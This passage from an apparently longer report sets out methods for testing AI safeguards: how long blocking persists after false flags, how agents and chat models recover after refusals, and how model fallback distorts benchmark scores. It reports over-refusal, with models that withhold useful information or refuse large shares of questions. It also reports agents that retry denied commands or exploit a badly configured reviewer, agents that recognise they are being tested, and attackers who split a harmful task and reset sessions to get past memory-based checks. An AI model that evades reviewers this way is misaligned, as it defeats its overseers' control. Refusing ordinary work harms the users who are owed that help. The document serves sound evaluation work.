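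How helpful a model's first answer is also doesn't predict how well it recovers. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 chat models on suspicious-sounding requests from simulated harmless users, who then explained what they wanted. GPT-OSS-120B's first answers supplied 10.5% of the harmless information the users needed, and Llama 4 Maverick's supplied 13.2%. By the end of the conversations, GPT-OSS-120B had supplied 52.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 37.0%.

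### What to measure

A test of persistence and recovery needs at least six measures.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| False positives per session | Share of harmless sessions with at least one flag |
| Harmful progress before detection | Harmful steps finished, or pieces supplied, before the first block |
| Blocking after a flag | Share of later harmless steps that the system blocks, minus the share it blocks in a clean session |
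| Steps until normal service | Harmless steps between the flag and the first run of ten that all pass on the original model |
| Harmless tasks completed after a flag | Share of tasks whose finished result is correct |
| Harmful tasks completed after recovery | Share of harmful tasks that succeed after a reset, an appeal or a fallback |

The third measure can change with distance. For a step that comes *d* steps after the flag, it is

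persistence(*d*) = *P*(block | flag *d* steps ago) − *P*(block | clean history).

If the system blocks 30% of README edits ten steps after a flag and 2% of the same edits in clean sessions, persistence(10) is 28 percentage points. With a classifier that rereads the flagged passage, persistence would probably stay high no matter how many steps had passed since the flag, while with a decaying risk score it would fall.

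Leaving out sessions that never recover can distort the fourth measure. Suppose ten sessions each get a mistaken flag. Six return to normal after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps, and four are still having trouble when the test ends at step 50. The average for the six is 3.3 steps, which makes the system look excellent, but the median for all ten is 6.5 steps, and 40% did not recover during the test. Measuring harmful progress has the same problem, so a missed attack should count at its full length, as in the tests of distributed attacks by Brown's team.

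Besides counting blocks, the tester has to check whether the agent finished the job, because an agent that gives up after its first denial will be blocked only once.

### A paired test

The most direct way to measure persistence is to give an agent the same harmless work after different histories. In the server example, the work could be 20 steps that update the README, run tests and rename a variable. The histories should be equally long and differ in only one passage.

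| History | The passage | Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A long list of product codes | None (this is the baseline) | None |
| Mistaken flag | The server's list of blocked addresses, which a classifier flags | Clean | The total effect of a false positive |
| Refused harmful request | A request to attack someone else's server, and the refusal | Mistaken flag | Whether the system treats misuse differently from a mistake |
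| Planted passage | A web page with text that an outsider wrote to trigger a safeguard | Clean | How much an outsider can disrupt the work |

Some extra caution may be justified after a real harmful request, but a README edit should still go ahead. This condition also continues past the point where Pramod and colleagues' refusal twins end.

*Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) offers a useful model for testing with planted passages. In its scenarios for the agent OpenClaw, a risk can appear early, for example in a tool description, but matter only when the agent reaches a sensitive action much later. If the agent notices the risk and handles it safely, the benchmark labels the whole session safe. A check that flags the session just because it contains suspicious text therefore misclassifies it.

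#### Separating the causes

Later steps may fail after a mistaken flag because a classifier is rereading the passage or because the provider has stored a restriction. Comparing the clean and mistaken-flag histories can't separate these causes, but adding two more conditions can.

| | No flag on record | Flag on record |
|---|---|---|
| Passage absent | Clean history | Mistaken flag, then the tester deletes the passage |
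| Passage present | The tester inserts the passage without triggering a recorded flag | Mistaken flag |

Suppose the system blocks 2% of later steps after a clean history and 60% after a mistaken flag. If deleting the flagged passage lowers the rate to 2%, the passage was causing the extra blocks. If the rate stays at 60%, something else is causing them. DeVilling's ChatGPT experiment had only the clean and fully contaminated conditions, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

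A provider can create all four conditions internally. With the provider's permission, an outside tester could approximate the one they can't create directly by loading the saved transcript into an account that has never had a flag. If the first harmless request then fails, the failure didn't require a stored restriction. The tester can check whether the model is following its own earlier refusal by deleting only that refusal.

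Fallback can also distort the comparison. Anthropic's sticky routing identifies a conversation by a hash of its opening, so a clean session that begins with the same words as a flagged one might go straight to the fallback model. Starting each run with a different project name should prevent this.

#### Distance, length and time

In an ordinary session, the transcript grows longer as the agent moves further from the flag. If blocking falls from 60% to 20% over 200 steps, the record of risk may have faded, or the classifier may be worse at finding the flagged passage in a longer text.

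The tester can vary the transcript's length and the passage's distance from the end separately by adding harmless material before or after the passage. In a 100,000-token transcript, moving the passage from token 95,000 to token 5,000 increases the distance from 5,000 to 95,000 tokens without changing the length. Cutting 90,000 tokens from before a passage at token 95,000 shortens the transcript to 10,000 tokens but leaves the passage 5,000 tokens from the end.

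Elapsed time is a third variable, because sticky routing lasts about an hour and some account restrictions last for days. An agent might finish 120 steps in ten minutes in a test but need two hours in real work. The tester should run the same steps at both speeds, then repeat them in a new conversation one day later and again one week later.

#### A divided task, with and without a reset

The harmful half of the test uses a task with parts A, B and C. In one condition, the attacker asks for all three in the same session. In the others, the attacker clears the transcript, opens a new conversation or changes account before asking for C. The tester also needs sessions that ask only for C, because a check may block some of those even without the requests for A and B.

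The figures below are invented, but they show why a test needs both halves.

| Recovery procedure | Harmless tasks completed after a mistaken flag | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Clear the transcript and every record | 90% | 70% |
| Clear the transcript but keep a list of supplied pieces | 88% | 15% |

The middle procedure would score best in a test with only harmless users, but having no recovery at all would score best if every user were an attacker. If requests for C alone succeed 72% of the time, clearing everything also removes nearly all the protection from remembering A and B.

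### What TraceSafe tests

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) tested whether safety checks can recognise a bad step in the middle of an agent's work. The researchers took sessions in which five models had completed tool-using tasks correctly, introduced one of 12 risks into each session, and cut it off at the affected step. For example, the agent sends a secret key to a tool that doesn't need it, a tool's output contains planted instructions, or the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. The researchers used code to make the structural changes, so they knew exactly where the problem was. The final set has 90 sessions for each risk.

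The researchers tested 13 general-purpose models and seven specialised guardrails. When the only options were "safe" and "unsafe", the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on unsafe and on harmless sessions) was about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose models tended to flag almost everything, and Qwen3-1.7B flagged every harmless session. Specialised guardrails often flagged almost nothing. The one based on Granite 3.3 correctly passed 99% of harmless sessions, but its detection rate averaged only 7% across the 12 risks. The paper gives this average as 13.6%, apparently because it includes the harmless sessions.

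Results improved when general-purpose models chose between "harmless" and four named kinds of risk. Qwen3-14B, the best of them, detected 83% of unsafe sessions and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless ones. That false alarm rate is still too high for a check that runs at every step. If errors were independent, a 16% chance of a false alarm at each step would interrupt more than four in five harmless ten-step sessions.

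Chen and colleagues also found that performance on TraceSafe correlated at about 0.8 with performance on a task that requires reading structured data, but at only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks. A model's resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will check an agent.

Accuracy stayed stable as sessions grew and was higher on sessions with 15 or more steps. This doesn't rule out the long-context failures described earlier, because accuracy was flat up to about 22,000 characters, or perhaps 6,000 tokens, which is short for an agent session. The longer sessions also came from different tasks, so length wasn't the only thing that changed.

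TraceSafe doesn't test contamination or recovery, because every unsafe session ends at the affected step. It can measure false positives, but not whether the check would allow the agent's next harmless action. It also doesn't test tasks that an attacker has split into harmless parts. A tester could extend it by adding a denial after the bad step and letting the agent continue the original job. The unaltered session would be the clean history in a paired test.

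### What happens just after a denial

OpenAI's test of how agents respond to a denial, mentioned earlier, starts at the point where TraceSafe stops. Each run takes place in a simulated workplace, and the agent fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured reviewer.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying, and exploited the weak configuration in 0.3%. In a slightly updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%. GPT-6 Luna also tried to get past the reviewer but never succeeded, while Astra and GPT-6 Sol did not try.

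OpenAI built the test after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned these particular tasks. OpenAI also ran it without the system-level safeguards, so the results describe the models themselves.

The scoring doesn't measure recovery, though. An agent that abandons the job after every denial would get the same perfect score as one that finds a safe way to finish it. To distinguish them, OpenAI would need to report how many tasks the agents completed after correct denials and how many after mistaken ones. In an update to the system card, OpenAI also warned that the absence of failures doesn't show that a model will respect every restriction in other settings.

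### Recovery after a mistaken refusal

Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring recovery, though only in chat. They started with 398 requests that sounded harmful but had harmless purposes, and simulated 5,970 conversations. Some users explained their purpose, while others only complained, repeated the request in different words or said things like "I see". The researchers used checklists averaging 18 items to measure how much useful information each user received.

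| Model | Useful information in the first answer | Without explanations | With explanations | Conversations with a harmful answer: first answer → with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 28.5% | 49.9% | 7.9% → 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 42.8% | 65.4% | 4.3% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 9.4% → 65.0% |

Qwen3-Next became the most useful of the 14 models but also had the largest increase in harmful answers, which a test of usefulness alone would not have detected.

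Explanations accounted for only part of the increase. A conversation's harm score is that of its worst answer, so a longer conversation has more chances to score badly. On a five-point scale, Qwen3-Next's average rose from 1.5 for the first answer to 3.3 without explanations and 3.9 with them, so most of the rise happened even when users explained nothing. The usefulness score has a similar bias because it counts an item if it appears in any answer.

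Recovery also depends on how users respond. Messages explaining the user's purpose raised the usefulness of the next answer by 16.4 percentage points compared with the model's average, while complaints and bare rewordings lowered it by 7.1 points. Simulated users who always explain themselves well would therefore make recovery look easier than it is.

All the users in this study had harmless purposes. A full test would also have attackers give the same explanations, to show whether a model is responding to good evidence or just to a plausible story.

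### Benchmark scores under fallback

Fallback also complicates testing, because a score published under one model's name may include another model's answers. Suppose Fable answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 57 right. A classifier blocks it from answering the other 40, and Opus answers 34 of those correctly. The score depends on how the tester counts the 40 refusals.

| Treatment of refusals | Score | What the score describes |
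|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 57% | The service without fallback |
| Use Opus's answers | 91% | The service with fallback |
| Leave them out | 95% | Fable on questions that its safeguards allow |
| Count them as successes | 97% | An upper limit on Fable's ability |

Counting refusals as successes makes sense in tests of dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model is the greater risk. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it does this in some of these tests to get a conservative upper bound.

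The differences can be just as large in practice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how several organisations dealt with Fable 5's refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, the testing company Vals AI reported a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the two models were about equally accurate, Fable refused roughly 40% of the questions. Vals AI's overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average across many subjects can hide the problem.

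Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, shows why scoring the two models separately doesn't fully isolate the effect of switching between them. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, and 22.0% overall. The switch may not explain the gap of about five points, because the tasks that triggered the safeguards may have been harder. To measure the effect of switching, a tester would need to run the same tasks on Fable without safeguards. The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of tasks, which doesn't fit well with the overall pass rate of 22.0%, since that rate implies that Opus took over in only about 15%.

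Testers therefore need to know which model produced each step of a long agent run. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, so testers who read only the answers could miss it. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, records both the model the tester requested and the model that answered for each response. It also counts the fallbacks in each task, including responses that sticky routing sent straight to the second model without a new refusal.

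By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output, and the task usually scores zero. UK AISI points out that this score looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can make Inspect stop with an error instead, which works well for a capability test, but a recovery test has to let the session continue. When a fallback model answers after the first model refuses, Inspect can't report the reason for the refusal because Anthropic's API leaves out its category.

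### How many sessions does a test need?

If a system fails in 1% of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent sessions is 0.99ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% therefore needs

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ 299.

A tester needs about 300 sessions without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If one session fails, the tester needs about 470 sessions in total to support the same claim. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure.

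The sessions have to be independent, so 300 steps in one session don't count as 300 trials. DeVilling's control group had no refusals in 40 image requests, but those came from only ten conversations, which show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%. Running 300 copies of one task has the same problem, because they may all succeed or fail for the same reason.

The number of sessions needed to compare two histories depends on how large the difference between them is. DeVilling's contrast was so large that 40 conversations were plenty. But a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% of sessions to 3% needs about 760 sessions with each history.

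Serious failures can be rarer still. OpenAI simulated 50,319 internal Codex tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and found misaligned behaviour at the third severity level or higher in 66 of them (0.13%). A test of 300 such tasks would have a 67% chance of finding no behaviour that severe.

### Attackers who adapt and classifiers that change

Attackers can't adapt in a fixed set of transcripts, so testers should also run live attacks in which attackers can see each refusal, change their wording and use every recovery route open to an ordinary user.

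Tests should also report the attacker's success rate by number of attempts. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI gives the attacker *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A recovery test could similarly give the attacker a budget of resets and report how many harmful tasks succeed after one, three and ten resets.

The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the test. In OpenAI's simulated Codex work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of recognising the test in 8.8% of sessions, against 2.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.75% in the original sessions. Replaying real work, with personal data removed, is therefore better than inventing every task, but it doesn't remove the problem.

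Benchmarks also contain a far higher share of misuse than real traffic. In a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, if a check catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 99% of the sessions it flags are harmful. In real traffic, most of the people it flags could be harmless, as in the earlier example with 100 attackers and a million harmless users. Testers should therefore report results for harmful and harmless sessions separately, so that a provider can weight them by its own rate of misuse. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common single-number summary, because it changes with the share of harmful items.

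Finally, the provider can change a classifier in the middle of a test without changing the model's name. The tester who found that Fable blocked all 15 biology questions warned that the result was a snapshot, and Anthropic has since retrained its biology classifier, so the same questions might now pass. If a tester ran all the clean sessions before such a change and all the flagged ones after it, the change could look like contamination.

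To avoid this, the tester should alternate between the histories throughout the test and record the date of each session. Rerunning a small, fixed set of transcripts every day also helps. If the verdicts on that set suddenly change, the tester should report the results from before and after the change separately.
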